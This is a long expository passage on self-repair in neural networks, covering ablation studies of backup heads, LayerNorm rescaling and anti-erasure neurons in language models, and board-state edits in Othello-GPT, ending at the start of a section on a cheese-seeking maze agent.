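The experiments cover one model and one type of prompt, and depend on reading intermediate layers through the output vocabulary. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this can be unreliable. When they applied the logit lens to the residual stream of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average word probabilities it gave at most layers differed from those of the model's actual output by around 4 to 5 bits. The same measure differed by only 0.0068 bits between the outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family. One reason for the logit lens's error is that a network can represent the same feature differently at different depths, while the unembedding matrix fits only the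 last layer.

This is a bigger problem for the hydra study's interpretation than for its arithmetic. With $\sigma$ fixed, a layer's contribution is its share of the final logit. But a layer with a small contribution may still contain the answer in a form that only later layers can use. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

A large contribution can also be misleading. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model completing "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The same kind of readout showed one first-layer head strongly favoring "bottom" over "top". When they gave that head unrelated text as input, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so the head could not have been using the sentence to choose the word. Heads two layers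 later were erasing about 91 percent of its output. Janiak and colleagues recommend combining the readout with activation patching, which also measures effects that pass through later components.

The readout also measures only one token's logit, which different kinds of information can raise. After an ablation, the logit for "baseball" might recover because the model has retrieved Honus Wagner's sport again. It might also recover because the prompt mentions a sport and baseball is a common one, in which case the network has restored the answer without the fact. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether layer 20 also replaced the features that layer 18 would have passed to later layers, and they listed a hydra effect for features as an open question.

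## How much open language models repair themselves, and why

GPT-2 small's backup heads and Chinchilla's hydra effect each appeared on one narrow kind of prompt. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text, using open models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They ablated single attention heads, whereas McGrath and colleagues had ablated whole layers. They found incomplete repair in the later layers of all three families. The repair varied so much that they doubted it had a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues proposed one in October 2026.

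### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested the Pythia models and the smaller GPT-2 models on a million tokens of The Pile, Pythia's training data. They compared each attention head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with how much that logit fell when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text.

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so the researchers averaged over the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. The model partly made up for the loss of many later heads, but ablating them usually still lowered the logit a little. Rushing and Nanda find this fairly reassuring for circuit searches, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Components near the cutoff may still be misclassified.

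They give no overall percentage for repair, because averages hide large differences between tokens. They plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. For two of the heads, the model restored part of the head's lost contribution on average, but individual tokens ranged from almost no repair to more than full repair. For the other two, the size of the head's contribution barely predicted the effect of ablating it. When repair exceeds the head's original contribution, ablating the head raises the correct token's logit, so the model does better on that token without the head. A failed ablation on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about what the same ablation would do on another.

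### Rescaling by LayerNorm

Pythia compensated for the loss of some heads even in its last layer, which has no attention or MLP layer after it. Pythia runs the attention heads and the MLP of each layer in parallel, so a head in the last layer can affect only the final normalization, called LayerNorm. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller factor, $S'$, which amplifies everything left in the stream.

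With nothing else responding, Rushing and Nanda show that the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. Nearly 40 percent of the head's contribution has come back although no component has responded. The rescaling multiplies the logits of rival tokens by the same factor, so it can't change which token ranks first.

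The results depend on the kind of ablation. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91 percent of tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been increasing that logit.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They treat this as a rough indication. Dividing by a direct effect close to zero gives extreme values, so they capped the restored share for each token between 0 and 100 percent. Rescaling often restored more than the head's whole direct effect, and they note that the average could partly reflect full repair on 30 percent of tokens. The paper also describes the figure as 30 percent of self-repair, which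 is a different quantity from 30 percent of the direct effect.

### Anti-erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues found MLP layers that lower the leading token's logit, and lower it less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced this behavior to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer and looked for the neuron that restored the most of the correct token's logit. That neuron had usually been lowering the logit, and it lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised the logit, so measuring only the layer would not have shown that the neuron lowered it.

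A small number of neurons can produce much of the self-repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, yet the most helpful neuron restored at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Roughly 40 percent of the neurons in the last layer also changed their contributions slightly, but these changes largely canceled out.

The neurons also differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Freezing one fixed set of neurons would therefore not reliably block this kind of repair.

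### Iterative inference

Neither mechanism explains why a later head would take over an earlier head's function. To explain this, Rushing and Nanda suggest the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer updates a draft prediction in the residual stream to reduce its remaining error.

Suppose the model has to copy a name. An early component writes a signal to the residual stream that a name is needed, and the first head able to copy the name does so and writes a second signal that the name has been copied. If a researcher ablates that head, the first signal remains without the second, and a later head copies the name instead. The later head would be recomputing the name from information that the ablation left intact. Training would not have to prepare the network for damage, because the later head can already copy names and is normally inactive only because an earlier head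 has done so.

Three observations support this account. GPT-2's backup name movers also copy names in other text, even when nothing is ablated. In the original task, they start copying when they are given the main name movers' usual input. And in GPT-2 Medium, one head contributes less when researchers add three times its own output to its input, as expected if that output signaled that the job was already done. But other heads contribute more under the same treatment, so this response is not general.

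Some evidence also counts against the iterative inference hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that induction heads, and heads that attend to the previous token, did not seem to be repaired. The name-copying circuit depends on several steps in a fixed order, which later layers cannot easily repeat. Iterative inference is therefore most plausible for simple final steps that many heads can perform, and Rushing and Nanda call it speculative.

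### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that some of the apparent noise comes from ablation itself, because the same procedure gives different doses on different prompts. To calculate a dose, let $m$ be the midpoint of a component's values on a true statement and a matching false one, and let $\Delta$ be the value on the other statement minus the value on the statement being run. Setting the component to $v$ then gives the dose

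$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Take a component with value 4 on the statement being run and 0 on its opposite, so that $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -4$:

| Value the researcher sets | Dose | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the clean run) | +1 | none |
| 2 (the mean of the pair) | 0 | removes it |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −1 | inverts it fully |

On the opposite statement, the component is already at 0, so zero ablation changes nothing and the dose is +1. The same operation is a full inversion on the other prompt.

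Under mean ablation, the dose can be far off when a pair's two values are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. The largest dose Ahmad and colleagues measured this way had a magnitude of 5.1.

Uneven doses could explain part of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw, but nobody has shown how much. Prompts drawn from ordinary text have no natural opposites, so a researcher would have to choose a contrast before the dose had any meaning.

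### The straight-line law

Ahmad and colleagues worked with Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which judged simple statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried 53 to 57 percent of the signal separating the two answers. They set these neurons to a chosen dose. They then swapped one later component's activation for its value on the opposite statement, with the dose still applied, and recorded how far the margin for the right answer fell. This fall is the later component's contribution, $E$, and it roughly followed a straight line:

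$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant is what the component contributes at dose 0, when the main neurons carry no signal. The slope $\gamma$ measures how its contribution changes with that signal. For one Mistral neuron, the constant is −0.39 and the slope is −0.40, so it lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 at dose 0 and by almost nothing at dose −1. A researcher who compared only the intact model with dose 0 would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.40. That looks like compensation, although the neuron still lowers the right answer's margin at dose 0.

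Of 81 later components, 68 counted as following the law because their slopes differed reliably from zero. This test did not measure how closely the responses fit a straight line. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

For a better test of the shape, the researchers fitted each line at doses +1, 0 and −1 and then measured the components at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. Adding a quadratic term cut the squared error to about one-sixth of the line's. The results are good evidence that the response is gradual, but they don't show that it is exactly linear, and it levels off beyond dose −1.

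The weights provide some evidence that the coupling exists before any ablation. In the four models, components tended to have steeper slopes when the direction they read from the stream was closer to the direction the main neurons write, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This alignment predicted a component's contribution in the intact model about as well, so the relationship is not specific to the slope.

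Renormalization played little part. Ahmad and colleagues checked one strongly responding neuron in each of three models and found that rescaling could account for at most 4.5 percent of the change in its contribution. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30 percent, because deleting a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, while exchanging a neuron's value for its opposite need not. Ahmad and colleagues recommend freezing the normalization in deletion experiments.

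Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out real backups, which would be components that barely respond to the signal in normal operation and become active only under ablation.

### What counts as a counterweight in GPT-2

Ahmad and colleagues then tested the law on the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small. They changed the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured the ten circuit heads in later layers that this could affect. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, which was seven times as steep as the next. Five of the seven were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

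Two other backups hardly responded. The remaining exception was the negative name mover 11.10, whose response was curved but became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled head 10.7. This suggests that 11.10 had been responding largely through that head.

Ahmad and colleagues call all seven heads counterweights and conclude that ablation releases an opposition that was there all along. But a negative slope shows only that a head's contribution rises as the main signal weakens. Two very different heads can have the same slope, as these invented numbers illustrate:

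| Head | Contribution in the intact network | Contribution with the signal removed | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the answer less | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Supports the answer more | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |

When the main heads fail, the first head only stops suppressing the answer, while the second, a backup that was already partly active, supplies more of it.

### Recruited backups or standing opposition

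Gong and colleagues describe the same heads as backups that the network recruits when the name movers fail. Several common measurements can't settle the disagreement, because both accounts predict the same result:

| Measurement | Standing opposition | Recruited backup |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution after the main heads are removed | rises | rises |
| Freezing the component's output at its intact value | lowers the margin further | lowers the margin further |
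| Weakening the main signal gradually | contribution rises from the start | contribution rises late if there is a threshold, or from the start if there is none |
| Ablating the component in the intact network | raises the margin | changes it little or lowers it |
| Ablating it after the main heads are removed | raises the margin less, or leaves it unchanged | lowers the margin clearly |

The last two rows distinguish the accounts by testing whether a component works for or against the right answer. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small directly contributed 0.57 to the margin in the intact network and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. As a group, they supported the right name before the damage and supported it more afterward. Rescaling doesn't account for this, since the backups kept about 80 percent of the increase in their importance when Gong and colleagues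 held the normalization fixed.

So the recruitment account better describes what the backup heads contribute. Ahmad and colleagues' account is stronger on how the heads respond, since the response grows gradually with the damage and shows no sign of a switch. It also fits the negative name movers well, because those heads oppose the right name in the intact network.

### Both responses in the same models

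Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the two responses on the same name-copying task. They ablated retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit, and divided the repair into weaker copy suppression, the net response of all other components, and rescaling.

After the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of the lost margin. Weaker suppression contributed 0.32, other components 0.51, and rescaling 0.14. Backups may not account for all of the 0.51, because it includes the MLP layers, where weaker opposition from anti-erasure neurons could also have contributed.

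The researchers also prevented selected heads from responding, by freezing their outputs at the final token. These are their results for the smallest and largest of six Pythia models, in logits:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Fall in margin with every head free to respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Fall with backups frozen | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Fall with backups and suppression heads frozen | 0.73 | 1.02 |

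The smallest model overcorrected, so its margin was slightly higher after the damage than before. Freezing its backups lowered the margin by only 0.15, and freezing the suppression heads as well lowered it by another 0.65. In the largest model, the backups mattered more: freezing them lowered the margin by 0.30, and adding the suppression heads lowered it by another 0.14. The balance between the two kinds of repair therefore differs between models, even on the same task.

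Another experiment separated copy-suppression heads from backup heads by what triggers them. Gupta and colleagues left the retrieval heads working but removed their output from the input to selected later heads. Copy-suppression heads responded, but backup heads hardly did, although they had responded to full ablation. The suppression heads seem to react to the missing output itself, and the backup heads to changes that its absence causes in intermediate components.

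Larger models restored less. When the ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, Pythia-410M restored all of it and Pythia-12B restored only about a quarter. One reason is that the larger model had less suppression to release, equal to about 5 percent of its margin compared with 25 percent in the smaller one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot in their middle layers and learn suppression to correct this. In the four smaller models, the margin measured at intermediate layers rose above its final value before falling. Suppression tended to grow along with this overshoot during training, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't show that one caused the other.

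The trend with size is somewhat uncertain because Gupta and colleagues counted only two suppression heads in each model, so they would have missed suppression spread over more heads in the larger ones. Size alone also doesn't reliably predict self-repair across tasks. Pythia-6.9B restored about a third of the loss in the freezing experiment when all heads could respond, while the middle layers of the similarly sized Chinchilla 7B restored about 70 percent on factual prompts.

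Repair can occur even when a damaged component is still running. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads to four bits, with deliberately poor settings. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the margin fell by only 0.54. An edit also leaves a component active with altered content, so similar compensation could follow.

### Vision and tabular models

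Removing a component can harm a network because the network loses what the component computed, or simply because the change disturbs a sensitive place. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated these two causes in a family of image classifiers that combine attention with another kind of sequence-processing block. They replaced a block's output with its average and measured the loss of accuracy. They then applied a disturbance of exactly the same size at the same place, but shuffled its values across channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed.

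In the smallest model, ablating a single block reduced accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled disturbances had nearly the same effect, and averaged over all blocks, the two differed by 0.016 points. The test can detect a difference where one exists, because in two attention-only image models, ablating some blocks reduced accuracy more than the shuffled disturbance did, by up to 4.2 points in one model and 1.0 in the other.

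Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest model at once, however, lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of their separate effects. Random disturbances of the same size, shuffled so that the blocks' changes stayed aligned with one another, lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, or 2.5 times the sum of their own separate effects. The remaining difference depends on what the blocks compute, so testing them one at a time greatly understates what they do together. Because Kousar and Zia measured accuracy and not each block's direct contribution, their results can't show whether later blocks responded to the damage or several blocks already held the same information.

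Models that predict missing labels in tables show little self-repair so far. Across four such transformers and 15 datasets, ablating a layer often left the prediction almost unchanged, but the layer's direct effect was usually close to zero too, so later layers had little to restore. No model showed clear repair in more than 11 percent of the combinations of layer and dataset, and one model showed none.

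## Board edits that Othello-GPT corrects in the next layer

The experiments in GPT-2 small, Chinchilla and Pythia mostly removed or damaged components. In Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal Othello moves, researchers left every component running and edited only the network's internal record of the board. When they flipped one disc in that record at one layer, the next layer restored the true disc. When they repeated the edit at each later layer, the flipped disc stayed and the predicted moves changed to fit it.

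Othello-GPT is a good test case because Othello's rules determine which moves are legal on any board, so a researcher can work out exactly what the network should predict after an edit. This is rarely possible for an agent whose goals are unknown.

### A network trained only on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the center. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change color. One move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc can change color many times in a game.

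*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names the square where a player put a disc, such as C4. The network never receives the board, the rules or the colors. It has eight layers, numbered 1 to 8, with eight attention heads each.

On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because another network trained on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves still made only 0.02 percent errors. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) used a stricter measure, the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves. This grew during the game and reached 7.1 percent at move 58.

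The network keeps a record of the board in its activations. A probe with one hidden layer misread only 1.7 percent of squares after layer 7, while linear probes trained to label discs as black or white misread more than 20 percent. Nanda and colleagues found that the network instead records each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. These labels swap after every move, so a linear probe for "black" has to read a signal that keeps changing sign. With the new labels, the accuracy of linear probes after layer 7 rose from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent.

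### Flipping one disc

To flip a disc, Li, Hopkins and colleagues used their probe in reverse. When researchers train a probe, they hold the activations fixed and adjust the probe until it reads the board correctly. Here they held the probe fixed and adjusted the activations until the probe read a board with one disc changed. Each step was

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}$$

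where $x$ is the residual stream at the last token, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board. The derivative gives the direction in which this error grows fastest, so each step moves the stream the opposite way.

Suppose it is black's turn, C5 holds a black disc, D5 holds a white one, and E5 is empty. Black can play E5 because it traps the white disc on D5. If an edit to the network's record of the board turns D5 black, E5 no longer traps anything in that row and becomes illegal unless it traps a disc along another line. If the network uses this record to predict moves, the probability it gives E5 should fall.

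### The next layer restores the true disc

Li and colleagues illustrate one case in which they turned the disc on C4 black after layer 5. The probe showed the change, but after layer 6 ran, it showed the original color again. When they repeated the edit after layer 6 and after each later layer, the network stopped restoring the original color. The paper's supplement shows 100 cases, but the one described here doesn't establish how often a single layer undoes an edit.

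A layer can restore the disc without detecting that anything is wrong. Suppose that positive numbers mean C4 is white, negative numbers mean it is black, and each layer adds evidence about the true color. In these invented numbers, layer 6 adds 5 and layer 7 adds 1, whatever the stream already contains:

| | After layer 5 | After layer 6 | After layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | +4 | +9 | +10 |
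| Edit after layer 5 only | −4 | +1 | +2 |
| Edit after layers 5 and 6 | −4 | −4 | −3 |

One edit fails because layer 6 outweighs it. The second edit lasts because layer 7 has little to add.

What attention heads at the last token read from earlier tokens depends on the stream at the last token. The correction might therefore also stop because repeated edits to that stream make these heads retrieve less of the true information. However, Li and colleagues report that edits made only in the deepest layers do change the board the probe reads. The correction thus seems to weaken there even without earlier edits, which makes the first reason more plausible.

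### Where the true color comes from

Othello-GPT has eight layers, so after 20 moves it has produced 160 sets of activations, one per layer for each move. An edit after layer 5 changes one of these sets. At layer 6, attention heads at the last move can read from the unedited streams of the other 19 moves.

The network normally works out the board this way. Nanda and colleagues found that, at each position, heads in the first layer copy information from earlier positions about which squares players have used. A probe's accuracy at classifying squares as empty or not rises from 76.8 percent before those heads run to 98.9 percent afterward. In a case study of one game, *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traced how heads combine the board computed at earlier moves with the changes made by the latest move.

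Heads that gather past moves also become less common toward the end of the network. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer Othello-GPT and classified its heads by which moves they attend to. In layers 3 to 6, at least 87 percent of heads tracked one player's past moves, compared with about 22 percent in layer 7 and 27 percent in layer 8. An edit after layer 5 is therefore followed by another layer made up mostly of these heads, while an edit after layer 6 is not. This fits the C4 case well, although the evidence comes from two separately trained networks.

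The correction is best described as recomputation. Earlier streams contain earlier boards from the other player's point of view, so the network has to swap "mine" and "yours" and apply the latest move rather than just copy a board. For a disc that hasn't changed color recently, though, an earlier stream holds something close to a duplicate.

Nanda and colleagues offered two other explanations for why single-layer edits fall short. One is that later layers still use information that earlier layers left in the edited stream. The other is the hydra effect. Replacing the entire stream helps distinguish the first explanation from recomputation, because it should remove everything about the true board from that stream. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a similar network and replaced the entire stream at the last token with activations calculated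 from another game's board. When Baldwin did this in an early layer, the true board mostly came back. It must have come from the streams of earlier moves, the only place later layers could still read that information.

Other kinds of self-repair remain possible. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda noticed that the last MLP layer acted as a counterweight, lowering one move's logit but lowering it less after an intervention elsewhere. Nanda suspected that dropout during training had also built redundancy into the network, but did not test this.

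Recomputation can also spread an edit instead of undoing it. Baldwin changed the network's record of whose turn it was from white to black after layer 1. The board did not change immediately, but the following layers built one that largely matched the new turn. The network still rebuilt a reasonable board when the edit came as late as layer 3. An edit to a fact that later layers use to compute the board can therefore succeed at a layer where an edit to the finished board would be overwritten.

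### How well repeated edits work

Li and colleagues tested the repeated edit on 1,000 positions where the altered board could arise in a legal game and 1,000 where it could not. If the altered board allowed seven legal moves, for example, they took the network's seven highest-scoring moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. As a baseline, they compared the unedited network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

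Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with their simpler edit, which adds a probe direction at every layer. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty".

| Edit | Average errors after the edit | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, layers 4 to 8, reachable boards | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Gradient, layers 4 to 8, unreachable boards | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Addition at every layer, flipping a disc | 0.10 | 2.72 |
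| Addition at every layer, erasing a disc | 0.02 | 2.73 |

Because the number of predictions equals the number of legal moves, each illegal prediction also means one missing legal move, which makes two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means about 60 illegal predictions across 1,000 positions, so at least 94 percent of positions had none. The result on unreachable boards is more impressive because no game could have led to those boards, so the network can't have learned the right answers for them from its training games.

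This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board to predict moves. So a researcher who had edited only one layer, seen little change and concluded that the board played no part in the predictions would have been wrong.

A weakness of the measure is that a newly legal move counts as predicted if it outranks the illegal moves, even if it is much less probable than the other legal moves. But Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the full probabilities with equal probabilities for all legal moves.

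Edits also worked less well when they began before layer 4, which Li and colleagues attribute to early layers not yet representing the board reliably. Edits confined to the last layers changed the board representation but left too few layers to compute new predictions from it.

Late in the game, the network may have a second way to find legal moves. Once a game reached about move 30, Nanda and colleagues could sometimes read the correct moves from an earlier layer than the correct board. Simple rules may be enough by then, because few squares are empty and most of those are playable. Editing the network's board representation in this phase still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so a shortcut, if one exists, doesn't prevent that representation from controlling the final prediction.

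### What an edit at one layer achieves

How much a single-layer edit achieves depends on the layer, the strength and what the researcher measures.

In Nanda's first case studies, reversing the sign of one disc's signal after layer 5 mostly changed the model's move predictions correctly. One edit that failed after layer 5 worked after layer 4. The newly legal moves usually remained less likely than moves that were already legal. Legal moves normally had a log probability of around −2 (about 14 percent), and illegal ones around −11 (about 0.002 percent). In Nanda's example of an incomplete edit, a move rises from −11 to −4 (about 2 percent). A researcher who looked only at the top move might call this a null result, although the move's probability had risen about a thousandfold.

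Baldwin obtained cleaner results in some positions. In one example, after he flipped two discs after layer 4, the network gave the newly legal moves the same probability as the other legal moves and stopped predicting the newly illegal ones. But an edit can also change more than intended. When Baldwin flipped A1, the neighboring disc on B2 flipped too, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlapped. The network then gave a low probability to B4, which was illegal with both discs flipped but would have been legal with only A1 flipped.

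To compare layers, Hazineh and colleagues took two possible next moves, ran the network on the second, and edited one layer so that the board represented there matched the position after the first. If the network used the board at that layer, its logits should resemble those it produces after the first move. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game.

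The edit had no apparent effect at layers 7 and 8, even though linear probes were most accurate there, reading 99.5 percent of squares correctly. The later layers presumably still contain the board after the network has used it, so a researcher who picks the layer with the best probe may edit a representation that the network no longer uses. The same problem appeared in a one-layer version of the network. A linear probe could read the board, but editing it did not change the network's moves because there was no later layer to use it.

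Baldwin replaced the whole stream in roughly 28,000 trials, with similar results. Replacements at layers 4 and 5 worked best. Earlier replacements tended to revert to the true board, while later ones deleted information that the network had already computed about legal moves. An edit at one layer can therefore have no effect either because it comes so early that later layers replace the edited board, or because it comes so late that they no longer use it.

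The effect of an edit depends on depth in much the same way when a language model does arithmetic. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) edited the representation of a number while Mistral-7B added 2936 and 3519. Editing layers 0 to 5 produced gibberish, editing layers 14 to 19 changed the answer to 12515, and editing layers 25 to 30 left the correct answer, 6455, unchanged. The edits had to cover enough layers to work, and the success rate for editing five consecutive layers peaked at about 70 percent.

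Not every network needs repeated edits. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) studied a network that navigates a taxi through city streets. The researchers changed its recorded position once, at one token in layer 11, the best layer in their search. In 93.0 percent of 200 scenes, the network then chose the move that led from the new position to the destination, compared with 8.0 percent when they used the records of random intersections. The prompt still contained the starting point and the move made from it, so the true position could in principle be recovered, but the layers after layer 11 may no longer have computed it. The result shows that a network won't necessarily use the unedited information available to it to undo an edit.

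### Editing a preference

One of Baldwin's experiments comes closer to editing a goal. Baldwin trained a network on games in which each player favored one corner of the board, choosing the legal move nearest to it 80 percent of the time. Probes of the middle layers identified the favored corner with 99 percent accuracy. Even in a network trained on unbiased games, they reached 93 percent, because the discs already on the board reveal much of the preference.

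Editing the preference at one layer didn't change the predictions. The edit also disturbed the network's representation of the board, which later layers gradually restored. Repeating the edit over several layers sometimes changed the top move to the one nearest the new corner, but the original top move remained more likely than the other legal moves. Baldwin never fully reversed the preference, and stronger edits made all moves, legal or not, about equally likely.

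The most likely reason is that the network could still infer from the earlier moves which corner the player favored. This preference belongs to the player whose moves the network predicts, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent's own goals would be as hard to edit. It does show how recomputation could make an edit to a preference fail, in a network where the preference demonstrably affects the predictions.

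### Reading one layer, controlling several

A probe at a single layer can read the board from Othello-GPT, but reliably changing the model's moves has taken edits at several layers. In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues argue that both facts are consistent with the network having a single world model. They compare the residual stream to scratch paper. Several layers write parts of the board to it and several layers read from it, so changing what one layer reads need not change what the next one reads.

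A researcher should also be able to control the network by editing the streams of all 20 moves at layer 5, without repeating the edit in later layers. Othello-GPT receives the list of moves only at the start, so everything it computes after layer 5 depends on the streams as they leave that layer. Editing all of them would remove the unedited activations that attention can still retrieve after an edit at only the last position.

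It is hard to decide what to write at the earlier positions. Each contains the board after a different move, so turning C4 black at move 20 requires a history in which it became black. An unreachable board has no such history. If the board is reachable, a researcher could copy in all the streams from a real game that ends with it. But the network would then predict the moves for that game whether or not it represented a board, because the copied streams replace all its information about the original game. An informative edit would have to change only the record of C4 at every position. Li and colleagues leave that method to future work.

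Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, came close to editing a whole layer, though for a different purpose. They trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled square names. They found a single rotation of the activations that translates one version into the other. With ordinary games as input, they applied this rotation to the residual stream, apparently at every position, and checked whether the network predicted correct moves under the scrambled names. Rotating any one of layers 1 to 7 gave nearly perfect predictions. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random guessing.

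This supports the idea that editing one layer can be enough when no true information remains elsewhere. But the rotation renames all the squares at once, which is very different from changing one disc.

### Edits that write the answer

Repeating an edit up to the last layer creates the opposite risk. The edit may change the output directly, without the network ever using the altered board. After layer 8, only the conversion to logits remains. If a researcher adds a direction $p$ with strength $\alpha$ at that point, and the final rescaling stays fixed, the logits change by

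$$\Delta\pi = \alpha\,p\,W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the stream into logits. If the direction for "E5 is empty" happens to raise the logit for playing E5, the edit will make that move more likely even though no layer has checked whether it is legal.

In MetaOthello, rotating layer 8 worked well for the first prediction of a game but worse and worse as the game went on. The paper describes this rotation as "effectively a late output remapping". Early in the game, the right answer is close to a simple translation of names, which the rotation can supply by itself. Later predictions depend on a more complicated board, and no layer remains to process the rotated version. Chawla and colleagues made their disc edits at all eight layers, which they warn "may over-intervene".

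In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) also edited every layer and got near-zero errors on 1,000 positions, even when they changed several discs. They tried ten edit strengths for each disc in each position, or 100 combinations for two discs. If they kept the best result, the edits would look more reliable than they would with one fixed strength.

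Writing the answer probably doesn't explain most of the success in Othello-GPT. For a given disc, direction and strength, the last-layer edit changes the logits in the same way on every board, apart from rescaling, but the correct change depends on the board. In the earlier example, turning D5 black makes E5 illegal only if E5 traps no white disc along another line. Some layer therefore has to combine the altered disc with the rest of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) places most of that work in layers 6 and 7, with layer 8 mainly cleaning up the output.

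The result for erasing a disc is more open to doubt. Late in the game an empty square is often a legal move, so the "empty" direction could raise the right logit by itself on many boards. This might partly explain why erasing a disc gives 0.02 errors and flipping one gives 0.10.

Researchers can check whether a repeated edit sets the predictions directly by making the same edit at the last layer alone. If the predictions change as much as they do with the repeated edit, the edit is probably setting them directly. Researchers can also stop the repeated edit before the layers that compute legal moves have finished, so that the network must compute its predictions from the altered board. In Othello-GPT, Hazineh and colleagues' edits at layers 7 and 8 had no effect, which is good evidence that changing the board that late does not by itself produce the right moves.

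## A maze agent that stores the location of its goal in many places

Researchers can test an edit to an agent's record of where an object is by moving the real object to the same place and comparing the results. This helps when the agent's goal is unknown, because there are no rules like Othello's to check the edit against. Mini and colleagues ran this test on an agent that looks for cheese in mazes. Moving the cheese redirected the agent better than editing the network's record of its location, which suggests that the edit missed other records of that location.

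### Cheese or corner

For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that leads to reward. The agent is a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a randomly generated maze and is rewarded only for reaching the cheese. They trained 15 versions, each with a different limit on where the cheese could be. Mini and colleagues mainly studied a version trained with the cheese always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and tested it with the cheese anywhere in the maze.

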